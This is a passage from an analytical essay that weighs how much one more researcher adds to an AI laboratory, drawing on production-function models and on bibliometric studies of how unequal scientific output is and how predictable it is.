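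Trammell thinks these tools have usually improved fast enough that a lack of researchers and equipment has mattered more. His main concern is a future in which millions of AI systems do research, so his argument has little bearing on a laboratory that grows from 1,000 people to 2,000. He also notes that this kind of limit has hardly been studied. In one experiment he proposes, larger and larger groups of AI agents would work on the same well-defined problem for a fixed period. Because the period is fixed, researchers could separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which they can't do with historical records.

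His remarks on diversity also apply to people. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. If so, a less able newcomer who thinks differently may contribute more than a researcher who shares the current staff's strengths and blind spots.

### Sharing computing power

Researchers also need experiment compute, the computing power a laboratory has for trying out ideas. Whitfill and Wu replace labour in the idea production function with research effort F, which combines experiment compute K and labour L:

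F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. The weight γ (gamma) sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and σ (sigma) measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, as when researchers make up for a shortage of chips by designing cleverer small experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and plenty of one can't make up for a lack of the other. As σ approaches zero, they become like taxis and drivers, where an extra driver without a taxi carries no passengers. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

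The table shows how research effort changes when a laboratory hires more people but buys no chips, assuming labour starts with a weight of one third.

| σ | Twice the researchers | A hundred times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 1.30 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.20 | 1.49 |
| 0.1 (strong complements) | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The effect of a hundredfold increase in researchers, which AI might bring, depends almost entirely on σ. For a doubling, σ matters much less unless it is close to zero, and the effect of a single hire depends on the starting weight. If the laboratory doubles both its researchers and its chips, F doubles in every row.

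Cunningham and colleagues explain how to estimate that weight. A company that spends well will hire until the last dollar spent on staff does as much good as the last dollar spent on chips. Labour's share of spending then equals the percentage by which research effort rises when labour rises by 1%. They cite an estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. At that share, 1% more researchers would raise research effort by a third of a percent. With a λ of 0.75, this would raise the rate of discovery by a quarter of a percent, so the marginal researcher would be worth about a quarter of the average researcher. This estimate is rough because a company's spending reflects its managers' beliefs about researchers and chips, which may be wrong.

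Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If computing power is a good substitute for employees, companies should have responded by buying far more of it per employee, and they did. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58.

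But the largest models also grew, and a test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis with a different input, the number of experiments a company could run on models close in size to its largest. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in their economic model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Depending on the input used, the same companies' records imply either that researchers can easily replace computing power or that they are nearly useless without more of it.

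Neither estimate deserves much trust. The staff figures include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from sources such as job postings. The most serious problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no records of experiment compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That would make experiment compute nine times training compute, though the definitions may differ. An error in this ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

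Critics of the CES formula object that people who use it treat today's mix of staff and chips as special. Applying the third row of the table to a laboratory with today's chips and a single researcher would imply, absurdly, that a thousand colleagues could speed up its work by no more than half. Defenders can reply that labour wouldn't have a weight of one third in such a laboratory. If the third row fits a laboratory of 1,000 people, the formula implies that it would work about 330 times as fast as it would with one researcher. The weight of one third makes sense only where companies are short of both researchers and chips, and their willingness to pay so much for both suggests that they are.

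The critics have a better argument from history. Computing power has grown far faster than staff for more than a decade. If the two were complements, people should by now be the only bottleneck, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their money on chips, but that share has not shrunk. Defenders can reply that the relevant input is the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, which has grown much less. That is plausible, but the same choice of input moved Whitfill and Wu's estimate from 2.58 to about zero, so the dispute depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

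### When a star chooses the experiments

The CES formula includes the number of researchers and chips, but not who decides which experiments to run. In Epoch AI's example of ten large experiments, the star researcher finds three insights because of better research taste, while very good colleagues all find the same two.

If the laboratory already employs the star and the very good colleague's two insights are among the star's three, hiring the colleague adds nothing. If the colleague instead learns from two of the ten experiments at random, they contribute an average of 1.4 insights that the star missed, nearly half the star's own output, despite having less taste. Epoch AI offers this only as an illustration and has no data on how much researchers' insights overlap. Complete overlap is a better assumption for copies of one AI model, whose biases Trammell describes as highly correlated, than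 for people with different training.

In work that reaches a huge market, a slight edge in ability can bring a much larger income. Because of this superstar effect, high pay for star researchers does not prove that they are much better than their colleagues. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, Taylor Swift earned $60–70 million from Spotify in 2025 and several other very famous singers earned $5–25 million, though few listeners would call her several times better. In the United States, an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while for truck drivers, who serve one customer at a time, the ratio is 1.4. A star AI researcher who earns a hundred times as much as a postdoc may therefore be only slightly better. The pay gap is stronger evidence that a larger number of less able researchers cannot replace a star, since a company that could get the same results from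 several cheaper researchers would have little reason to pay for the star. However, part of the star's pay may be for a competitor's secrets.

### Division of labour

In the models so far, ordinary researchers do the same kind of work as the star, only less well. These researchers can be worth much more if they do different work. In the economist Luis Garicano's theory of "knowledge hierarchies", less expert workers deal with common problems and pass the rare, difficult ones to specialists, who then spend their time only on problems that nobody else can solve.

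Suppose every research project raises ten problems that each take a researcher one day to solve. Eight are routine, such as finding out why a training run crashed, and two are so hard that only the laboratory's star researcher can solve them. The star would finish a project every ten days working alone, while an ordinary researcher working alone would never finish one. If four ordinary colleagues solve the routine problems, the star needs only two days per project. The laboratory then finishes five times as many projects as the star did alone, so each colleague adds as much output as the star originally produced.

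A fifth colleague adds nothing, because the star has no time left. The gain is smaller if the star needs half a day to understand each problem that colleagues pass on. Every project then takes three of the star's days, and output rises 3.3-fold rather than fivefold. A better star makes ordinary colleagues more useful. One who solved each hard problem in half a day could keep eight colleagues busy instead of four. Large differences in ability are then a reason to hire more ordinary people, as long as they do work that would otherwise take up the star's time.

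Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models such bottlenecks more generally. In his model, a discovery needs many different tasks, and the rate of progress is a kind of average of how much gets done on each. An exponent θ (theta) determines the kind of average. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, so doing more on one task makes up for doing less on another. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest values. If two tasks both start at 1 and one of them rises to 10, the ordinary average rises to 5.5 but the harmonic mean only to 1.8. However much that task improved, the harmonic mean would never exceed 2.

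Jones uses the model to study the "marginal return to intelligence", which is how much faster research goes when the intelligence applied to it increases. He takes the phrase from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. For a small improvement in the machines that do some of the tasks, the return equals those machines' share of research spending. For large improvements, the return falls as other tasks become the bottleneck. If machines account for a third of spending and θ is −1, infinitely productive machines would raise the rate of progress only 2.25-fold.

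Jones varies the ability of machines but treats all human labour as equally productive, so applying his model to stars takes an extra step. Suppose that a star is ten times as productive as the previous staff, at the same cost, on tasks that take up a third of spending. The laboratory moves money from those tasks to the others, which reduces their share of spending to 14%, and progress speeds up by a factor of 1.68. The better the star, the more progress depends on the rest of the staff. In this example, a 1% improvement in everyone else's productivity raised the rate of progress by 0.67% before the star arrived and raises it by 0.86% afterwards.

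All of this requires θ to be well below zero. Jones reports that he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated it in 2019 for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found negative values in all of them, with a median of about −1. Those estimates are more relevant to stars and their colleagues than Jones's examples about machines, because they come from differences between people who worked together. Taken literally, a θ of −1 means that a researcher of ability 10 and a partner of ability 1 achieve less together than two researchers of ability 2. An ordinary colleague on an essential task can therefore hold a star back, and a laboratory may gain more by replacing the weakest colleague on such a task than by finding a better star.

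Jones also points out that a computer takes a minute to do a calculation for a large regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. He concludes that other tasks must be holding it back. He expects weaker bottlenecks in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, than in fields that depend on experiments, such as drug development. AI research has features of both, since much of the work is software but large experiments are slow and expensive.

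The ordinary researcher's role also depends on what AI systems can do. If they solve the eight routine problems for less than a person costs, the star no longer needs four assistants. A newcomer then adds much only if they can solve some of the hard problems or do another essential task that AI systems still do badly.

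## Publication and citation records of how unequal researchers are

The value of one more researcher depends partly on how heavy-tailed the distribution of ability is. Nobody can observe ability directly, so people who study science have counted papers and citations instead.

### How many papers people write

In 1926, the American statistician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of 6,891 authors in *Chemical Abstracts*, an index of chemical research, between 1907 and 1916. He also counted the contributions of physicists in a reference work. About 60% of the people had made a single contribution, and the number who had made n contributions was about 1/n² of the number who had made one (Coile, 1977, *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*). Under this pattern, known as Lotka's law, for every 100 people with one paper, there would be 25 with two, 11 with three and one with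 ten.

Lotka's law describes the number of people with exactly n papers, while the tail exponent α describes the number with more than n, so α is one lower than Lotka's exponent. Lotka's exponent of 2 therefore corresponds to an α of 1, at which the mean is infinite. But his data don't support a tail that heavy. Zener (1970) replotted them and found that they diverge rapidly from the Pareto line among the most prolific authors. In *Lotka's inverse square law of scientific productivity*, Bensman and Smolinsky found that Lotka had cut off much of the upper end of his data before fitting the law. He had also judged the fit by drawing a straight line through points on logarithmic scales, a method that statisticians now consider unreliable.

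The historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed Price's law, by which √N of a field's N authors write half of its papers. For the 6,891 authors in Lotka's chemistry data, that would be 83 people, but the 83 most prolific wrote less than 20% of the papers. Lotka's inverse-square law would come close to Price's law if there were no limit on how many papers one author could write. The top 85 or so authors would then account for half of the total. But the most prolific would have about 4,200 papers in ten years, more than one a day, which is far more than real authors write.

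Under Price's law, the √N most prolific of a field's N authors write half of its papers. Paul Nicholls tested this on 50 sets of data in 1988 and found that the top √N authors wrote well under half. Earlier work had suggested that about 15% of authors write half of the papers. Lotka's law fit better once Nicholls let its exponent vary. The exponent was about 2.5 in the sciences and humanities and 3 in the social sciences, which correspond to α values of 1.5 and 2. At α = 1.5, the top 12.5% of authors write half of the papers, whatever the size of the field. Under Price's law, that share would be 10% in a field of 100 authors and 0.1% in a field of a million.

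Price's law describes how authors divide a field's total output, not how that total changes when more people join. Some people infer from it that output grows only with the square root of headcount, but this would not follow even if the law were accurate. Under Lotka's law with a fixed exponent, doubling the number of authors doubles the number at every level of output, including the highest.

### Power law or lognormal?

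Larger databases have not settled the shape of the tail. In *Publish or perish*, Fronczak, Fronczak and Hołyst examined over 3 million authors in INSPEC, a database of physics, electrical engineering and computing, from 1969 to 2004. A lognormal distribution fitted the number of papers per author well, but so did two Pareto-like power laws joined together, with an α of about 1.9 among the most prolific authors.

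The top 1% of authors hold roughly a quarter of all authorships, according to the lognormal fit. That figure exaggerates the inequality among working researchers, because many authors write one or two papers and leave science, and the heavy tail came from people who had published for at least 18 years. Fronczak and colleagues also identified authors by surname and initials, so several people named J. Smith could be counted as one very prolific scientist.

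Output also differed between generations. According to the fitted curves, scientists with long careers who began publishing in 1975 added about 10 papers each over the next 17 years, while those who began in 1987 added about 23. A ranking by total papers therefore partly reflects when people started publishing. The later group may have published more because of better tools, such as computers, or stronger pressure to publish.

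In *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of the Number of Papers within Scientific Journals*, Delabays and Tyloo (2022) counted papers per author in 14 journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. A pure power law failed a statistical test in all 14, and most had fewer highly prolific authors than the fitted power law predicts.

In 2012, the management researchers Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis concluded from 198 samples, covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, that individual performance follows a power law rather than a bell curve. Spain, Credé and colleagues (2017), in *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law?*, replied that this conclusion did not follow from the premises, and added the lognormal distribution to the comparison. Performance can depart from a bell curve without following a power law. Aguinis and two colleagues later concluded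 that distributions with thinner tails than a power law fitted most samples of individual output.

How unequal people appear depends as much on the measure chosen as on the curve fitted to the data. Daniel and Todd take several light-tailed examples from another reply, by Beck and colleagues, including the points professional basketball players score per minute on court. Coaches give good players more minutes, so total points are more unequal than scoring rates. Similarly, a researcher's total number of papers depends on how much time, money and help they get. Daniel and Todd give little weight to this whole exchange because they doubt the statistical methods behind its more specific claims.

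The choice between a power law and a lognormal matters most for predictions about extremely rare researchers. To estimate what typical newcomers would add, a laboratory needs a simpler number, the share of output that comes from the top researchers.

### The share of the top 1% and the top 10%

Daniel and Todd's review, published in March 2021, gives these shares for several groups of researchers. The figures for physicists come from a model that Roberta Sinatra and colleagues fitted to the careers of 2,887 people who had published regularly for at least 20 years.

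| Group | Measure | Top 1% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists with long careers | Papers | 4.0% | 24% |
| Physicists with long careers | Citations | 7.2% | 34% |
| Mathematicians with at least 133 papers | Papers | 4.0% | 20% |
| *Nature* authors with the equivalent of at least one solo paper there | Papers in *Nature*, divided among co-authors | 14% | 38% |
| *Nature* authors with roughly above-average citations | Citations to those papers, divided among co-authors | 26% | 51% |

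These shares come from fitted curves, not direct counts, and Daniel and Todd have little confidence in the curves' exact shapes. They also warn against comparing different populations directly. The *Nature* rows leave out most of the journal's authors, and a scientist with one paper in *Nature* may have published fifty elsewhere.

No single Pareto distribution matches both the top 10%'s and the top 1%'s share of the physicists' citations. The first share implies an α of about 1.9 and the second an α of about 2.3, so the tail gets thinner further out, as a lognormal tail does. The forum reader guessed that the top 1% of AI researchers contribute 10% of the ideas, which would be slightly too high a share for the physicists' citations.

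All of these groups exclude people who published little or nothing. *An investigation on the skewness patterns and fractal nature of research productivity* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Soldatenkova, 2017) avoids this problem by starting from the official list of Italian professors. It measures the output of 31,532 professors in 180 fields from 2009 to 2013, weighting each publication by its citations relative to similar work and by the professor's share of the authorship.

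Abramo and colleagues found that in an average field of chemistry, 67.7% of professors were less productive than the field's mean, compared with 50% in a bell curve. If productivity followed a lognormal distribution, the top 1% would produce about 8% of the output, close to the figure for physicists' citations. The upper part of a Pareto distribution has the same shape as the whole, but the two were closely similar in only three of the eleven chemistry fields. These results support a moderately heavy tail and give little support to a universal power law.

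### How modest advantages multiply

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for inventing the transistor, studied the publications of staff at several research laboratories, including 88 people at Brookhaven National Laboratory. He found that their output was roughly lognormal, and in 1957 he offered an explanation for that shape.

Shockley argued that publishing a paper requires eight abilities. A scientist must think of a good problem, work on it effectively, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write it up well, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist with revisions. If output is proportional to each ability, the advantages multiply, so someone who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight produces about 26 times as much (1.5⁸).

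The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. A sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, so a product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution. Suppose each ability is lognormal, and one person in six is at least 28% better at it than the median. The top 1% at any one ability then account for about 2% of its total. If the eight abilities are independent, the top 1% in overall output produce about 5% of all the work. If the same people are best at everything, the share rises to 37%.

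The argument applies most directly to people who work alone. If colleagues take over four of the eight steps and do them equally well for everyone, the 26-fold gap shrinks to fivefold. Researchers' output may be much less unequal in a laboratory with good engineers, editors and managers than it would be if the same people worked separately. A newcomer who is excellent at one step and poor at the rest would publish little alone but might be very useful there.

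### Equal ability, unequal records

Even a very heavy tail doesn't prove that people differ in ability. Sociologists distinguish the "sacred spark", a lasting difference in talent and motivation, from cumulative advantage, in which early success makes later success more likely. For example, a researcher with one successful paper finds it easier to win a grant, hire assistants and write the next. Cumulative advantage is also called the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (Mingers and Leydesdorff, 2015) traces the idea to the sociologist Robert Merton and to Price.

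Chance without cumulative advantage produces only mild inequality in the number of papers. If 1,000 equally able researchers publish at random moments and average ten papers each, the top 1% write about 2% of the total. If they instead each start with one paper, and a person's chance of writing the next one is always proportional to the number they already have, then after many papers the top 1% hold 5.6% of the total and the top 10% hold 33%. Equally able researchers can therefore end up with a distribution of papers that is more unequal than the physicists' papers and almost as unequal as the physicists' citations.

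The tail becomes heavier if new people keep arriving. If newcomers write half of all papers and earlier authors write the rest in proportion to their past output, the number of papers per author follows a power law with an α of 2. Delabays and Tyloo added retirement to a similar process. Retirement limits how many papers each person can accumulate, so the tail becomes lighter than a power law, as it was in the journals they examined.

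A model's ability to reproduce a distribution is weak evidence that it describes the cause, since Shockley's product of abilities produces a similar distribution. It helps to follow the same people over time. Fronczak and colleagues found that the distribution of papers within a generation was close to exponential early in its members' careers and became heavy-tailed as they aged. They take this as partial confirmation of cumulative advantage, but differences in output would also grow over the years if some people learned faster than others.

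Another test is whether the tail changes shape when institutions, such as the rules of competition, change. If it does, and people's talents presumably have not changed, institutions must be responsible for part of that shape. Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis (2026), in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, apply this test to American biology and computer science faculty competing for federal grants, comparing success in different institutional eras. They consider it unclear when a heavy tail reflects runaway dominance and when it reflects a fair opportunity for skill to accumulate.

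The cause of the tail matters for hiring. If it is cumulative advantage, newcomers may have short records only because they have not yet had a grant, a good team or enough computing power. With these resources, they might be as productive as the current stars, but if the total is fixed, other researchers would get less.

### Whether the best work builds on the rest

According to the Ortega hypothesis, ordinary researchers matter even if they make no important discoveries. For example, a theorist may need hundreds of routine measurements to see a pattern. If this is right, a field that hired only top researchers would soon run short of the routine results they build on.

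In their 1972 study of physicists, the Coles reasoned that if important papers depended on many obscure contributors, those papers would cite them. They found that even minor papers disproportionately cited eminent physicists, so they suggested that science might advance just as fast with fewer scientists.

This inference is much stronger than the evidence. Papers can cite some physicists "disproportionately" and still cite everyone else many times. Cumulative advantage also affects citations. An author choosing between two equally useful papers may cite the one by the famous physicist because readers will recognise it.

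Bornmann and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2010, using articles and conference papers published in 2003 in the life, health, physical and social sciences, and the earlier papers these cited. They reasoned that if the Ortega hypothesis was right, highly cited and moderately cited papers would cite middling work to the same extent. If the Newton hypothesis was right, highly cited papers would cite highly cited work more often than moderately cited papers do. They found the Newton pattern in all four areas, and suggested that it might be best to concentrate limited funds on outstanding scientists.

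The result shows that highly cited papers rely more on top work than other papers do, but it doesn't show that they could do without less prominent work. Suppose highly cited papers devote 30% of their references to top work and moderately cited papers devote 20%. The Newton hypothesis would pass the test, even though 70% of the references in highly cited papers would be to less prominent work.

The test also ranks papers rather than the people a laboratory would hire. The top tenth of the long-career physicists received 34% of the citations, and the rest received 66%. Researchers with unremarkable records may well write some of the papers on which later discoveries build. If so, a field that dismissed them would also lose some of its top work.

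The most serious objection to citation tests of the Ortega hypothesis is that citations miss much of the help researchers give one another. A scientist may depend on a colleague's code, a carefully cleaned dataset or a good teacher without citing any of them. Failed attempts are even less visible. If ten people try a method without success and mention it over lunch, an eleventh can save six months by not trying it, but their help won't appear in any reference list. Ordinary researchers probably supply a good deal of this help, so citation tests are biased against the hypothesis, though nobody knows by how much.

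Databases miss published work too. Mingers and Leydesdorff describe a study of three British business schools that had produced 4,600 publications. Web of Science, one of the main citation databases, contained 1,004 of them and none of the conference papers. Coverage is much better in the natural sciences, but AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences. Leading companies also keep many of their methods secret, so a person whose idea greatly improved a commercial model may have no recent publications.

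### From shares of output to the marginal researcher

Suppose output in the laboratory of 1,000 researchers is as unequal as citations among the long-career physicists. If the laboratory hires 1,000 people who resemble its staff below the top tenth, output rises by about 73%, and the advance due in twelve months comes in about seven. If output is instead as unequal as citations among the *Nature* authors, it rises by 54% and the advance comes in just under eight months. None of these records shows a concentration like that of Y Combinator's founders, where the top 1% hold 80%.

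Ordinary newcomers would add more than these estimates imply if luck or cumulative advantage explains part of the inequality, and less if citations understate how much more valuable the best work is. For example, if a physicist's real contribution rose with the square of their citations, the top 1%'s share would rise from 7% to about 28%, assuming a lognormal distribution.

The estimates also assume that the total contribution is the sum of individual contributions, which cannot be confirmed from publication records. If a journal prints 100 papers a year, a newcomer's paper may displace someone else's, adding to the newcomer's record without increasing the number of papers the journal prints.

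Co-authorship hides the difference in another way. If two researchers each write a paper alone, each has one paper. If four researchers work in pairs and write two papers, each still has one, although output per researcher has halved. Something similar has happened across science. The book chapter *Productivity of a scientist* describes an analysis of over 53 million authors, which found that individual productivity stayed quite stable over the past century as the number of scientists grew exponentially, while publications per capita fell. Individual records alone would not show that fall.

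## Studies that try to identify exceptional researchers early

Publication records show how unequal researchers' output has been, but a laboratory has to choose whom to hire before it sees their output. If it can recognise exceptional researchers in advance, it can hire only those few. Otherwise it has to hire many people to find them, and part of the value of one more researcher is the chance that they turn out to be exceptional.

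### How good a hiring test needs to be

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a laboratory and 100 of them, the top 1%, would do exceptional work there. The laboratory tests everyone and hires those with the highest scores. Scores and later performance both follow a bell curve. The correlation between them measures how well the test predicts performance, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one.

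| Correlation between test and performance | Exceptional people among 1,000 hires | Exceptional people among 100 hires | Hires needed to get half of the exceptional people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 0.3 | 31 | 6 | 2,100 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 13 | 900 |
| 0.7 | 78 | 27 | 300 |

Even with a correlation of 0.7, a laboratory that hires only 100 people misses 73 of the 100 it wants. If it hires 1,000, it gets 78 of them and 922 others. The table depends only on how people rank, so it also holds for heavy-tailed output, such as a lognormal distribution, if the correlation is with the logarithm of output.

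Whether hiring 1,000 people is profitable can depend on the quality of the test. Suppose an exceptional researcher produces 10 units a year, anyone else produces 1, and each employee costs the equivalent of 1.2. Then 1,000 people hired at random produce 1,090 units and cost 1,200. If they are chosen using a test with a correlation of 0.3, they produce 1,279 units, and with a correlation of 0.5, they produce 1,468. In all three cases, nearly everyone the laboratory hires costs more than they produce.

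The psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues reviewed the research on hiring methods in 2022. They estimated an average correlation with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, and 0.31 for tests of general cognitive ability. Earlier reviews had put cognitive tests at about 0.5. Sackett and colleagues argued that those reviews had overcorrected for the fact that employers see only the performance of people they hired. With a correlation of 0.42, the laboratory would find 43 of the 100 exceptional people among its 1,000 hires. But these averages cover many kinds of jobs, and performance may be harder to predict in research than in most of them.

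### Hits and attempts

A researcher's past work might be a better guide than a test. The psychologist Dean Simonton proposed that every work a scientist produces has, on average, the same chance of becoming a hit. This is the equal-odds rule, which Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, write as:

H = ρT + u

H is the number of a scientist's hits, T is the total number of their works, ρ (rho) is the average hit rate, and u is the individual's deviation from it. If one paper in ten becomes a hit, 20 papers yield two hits on average and 40 yield four. The rule implies that people who publish more have, on average, the same hit rate as people who publish less. Individual hit rates can still differ, since some "perfectionists" publish little but nearly always well, and some "mass producers" publish a lot that hardly anyone cites.

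If a paper's chance of becoming a hit doesn't depend on how prolific its author is, a prolific beginner is a good prospect only because they will publish more papers. Two researchers who each publish half as much would together produce as many hits on average, so a laboratory could replace one prolific researcher with several less prolific ones.

Forthmann and Dumas tested the rule on 50 eminent American neurosurgeons. The number of papers a surgeon had written as first author correlated at 0.61 with citations and at 0.86 with the number of those papers that were cited at least once. The second correlation is high partly because the cited papers are a subset of all the papers. The data mostly fitted the rule, but six surgeons had clearly higher citation rates than nearly all of the others. An earlier ranking based on output and impact placed another surgeon, Elsberg, in the top ten, but he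 had one of the lowest citation rates of the 50. An employer who judged him by his number of papers would have badly misjudged the quality of his typical paper.

Larger comparisons give the rule mixed support. Michalska-Smith and Allesina (2017), in *And, not or*, compared the papers of each member of the US National Academy of Sciences across different years. In a member's more productive years, their best paper received more citations and their worst paper fewer, as one would expect from more draws from the same distribution. Hönekopp and Kleber (2008), in *Sometimes the impact factor outshines the H index*, studied articles by board members of a virology journal and found that an article's odds of becoming a hit did not seem to depend on its author's eminence.

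By contrast, *Quantity and/or Quality?* reports that in the natural sciences and engineering, the life sciences and psychology, more prolific researchers had a larger share of top-cited papers among their publications. Several less productive colleagues therefore can't fully replace one prolific researcher in these fields. In computer science and mathematics, though, the most productive group had no more top-cited papers per person than the group just below it.

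### A personal factor behind the luck

The equal-odds rule leaves open how much hit rates differ between people and whether the differences last. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) tried to answer both questions in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, using the records of the long-career physicists whose shares of papers and citations Daniel and Todd reported.

One study of physicists found that the paper with the most citations in its first ten years was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of a person's papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn won one for work he published late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists published their most-cited paper in their first twenty years, but shuffling the order of each person's papers produced the same pattern. The timing therefore depended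 on when people published most, and their papers showed no sign of getting better or worse over their careers. Someone who will write 50 papers has an 80% chance of publishing the best one after the first ten.

Sinatra and colleagues then asked whether the physicists differed in anything but the number of papers they wrote. They first tried a model in which everyone's papers draw their citations from the same distribution. It couldn't reproduce how the citations of a physicist's best paper rose with the number of papers, or with the success of the physicist's other papers. They replaced it with a model in which:

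citations = Q × p

Here p is the project's potential, which is a matter of luck and has the same distribution for everyone. Q is a personal factor that stays the same throughout a career. A physicist with a Q of 4 gets twice as many citations from a given project as one with a Q of 2.

Luck and Q are both roughly lognormal, but luck varies much more. The variance of the logarithm is 0.93 for luck and 0.21 for Q. A project one standard deviation luckier than average gets 2.6 times as many citations, while a physicist one standard deviation better than average gets 1.6 times as many from the same project. Q accounts for only about 18% of the variation between single papers. If all the physicists had written the same number of papers, differences in Q would have given the top 1% about 3% of expected citations. The top 1%'s actual share is 7%, because some physicists also write far more papers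 than others.

Q matters much more for very successful papers. By these estimates, a physicist with a typical Q needs to write nearly 6,000 papers, on average, to produce one that receives 200 citations in ten years, while a physicist at the 99th percentile needs about 150. If everyone wrote the same number of papers, the top 1% by Q would write nearly a fifth of all papers that successful. These figures rely on the far tail of a fitted curve, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. But a modest lasting difference between people can give a few of them a large share of the rarest successes and only a small share of the total. How much a laboratory loses by hiring ordinary researchers depends on whether it needs many useful results or a few extraordinary ones.

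### How many papers it takes to estimate Q

It is hard to estimate a researcher's Q from a single paper because a paper's success depends mostly on luck, but luck averages out over many papers. Sinatra and colleagues report that the error falls below 10% after 20 papers. The variances they publish suggest an error closer to 20%, but even that is small compared with the differences between physicists, whose Q ranged from about 1 to 10.

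The variances also show how well a shorter record would work as a hiring test. The last column gives the share of the top 1% of candidates by Q that an employer would find by choosing the 10% with the highest estimated Q.

| Papers in the record | Correlation between estimated and true Q (logarithms) | Share of the top 1% found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 44% |
| 3 | 0.64 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.73 | 82% |
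| 20 | 0.90 | 99% |

By these estimates, one publication is about as informative as a structured interview, and five are much more informative than any hiring method in Sackett's review. But the estimates use ten years of citations for every paper, and first-time job applicants have no papers that old. By the time an employer could count ten years of citations for 20 papers, the candidate would be well into their career, since the typical physicist in the sample wrote only about thirty papers in at least twenty years.

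The evidence that Q is stable is fairly good. Sinatra and colleagues took 823 scientists with at least 50 papers and estimated Q separately from the first and second halves of their work. For 95% of them, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would explain. Forecasts of later success were less reliable. The model used each scientist's first 20 papers to predict a range for their later h-index, a common measure of citation impact. Only 71% of scientists fell within two standard deviations of the prediction, compared with the about 95% expected if the model captured all of the uncertainty.

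The sample also leaves out young scientists who quit early, as Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge. Those are the people a laboratory would most like to tell apart from future stars.

Q is not necessarily a measure of ability, either. Sinatra and colleagues say that the mathematics stays the same if Q reflects some other lasting factor, and they could not determine how it depends on education or on the institution where someone works. If a good institution produces a high Q, a laboratory that hires the researcher away may get less than it paid for. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) goes further and argues that talent may not be needed to explain the pattern. In an older model, scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of those papers' references, so papers become famous by chance. According to the article, an upgraded version could also produce scientists with many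 highly cited papers.

A person's typical impact might also change over time. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) points out that the Q model explains differences between people and was not designed to explain changes within a career. If people have limited periods of unusually good work, an employer who hires someone at the height of one will overestimate that person's later work.

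### Forecasts from early careers

Most attempts to predict careers have used the h-index, the largest number h such that a person has h papers with at least h citations each. Its inventor, the physicist Jorge Hirsch, argued in *Does the h-index have predictive power?* (2007) that it predicts future achievement better than total citations, citations per paper or number of papers.

Acuna, Allesina and Kording (2012), in *Predicting scientific success*, built a formula that combines a scientist's current h-index, number of papers, years since first paper, number of different journals published in and number of papers in leading journals. According to Northwestern University's *Predicting the Future Success of Scientists* (2012), the formula was more than twice as accurate as the h-index alone for life scientists.

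Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science*, applied the formula to 762 physicists, biologists and mathematicians. At first it seemed to work very well. Among prominent physicists and biologists, it accounted for about 75% of the variation in the h-index fifteen years later. But the h-index can never fall, so the future value contains the present one. If yearly gains were pure luck, the correlation between the h-index after t years and its value Δt years later would still be:

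√(t / (t + Δt))

A forecast made ten years into a career and looking five years ahead would account for 67% of the variation (10/15) even if it contained no information about who will do well next. Such a forecast made after three years and looking ten years ahead would account for 23% (3/13). The formula therefore looks better for older scientists partly because more of their final score is already fixed.

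Penner and colleagues confirmed this by randomly reassigning each year's papers among the researchers. This removed any difference in quality between the researchers, but their h-index still seemed highly predictable. Predictions were much less accurate for the increase in the h-index, which is what would benefit a new employer, and they were even less accurate for assistant professors and other young researchers.

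*The case for caution in predicting scientists' future impact* (Penner, Pan and colleagues, 2013), an article on 100 assistant professors of physics, showed that the formula worked fairly well up to six years ahead for researchers at all career stages pooled together, but much worse for those in their first few years. A later review, *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), concludes that such forecasts are almost entirely unreliable for early-career researchers.

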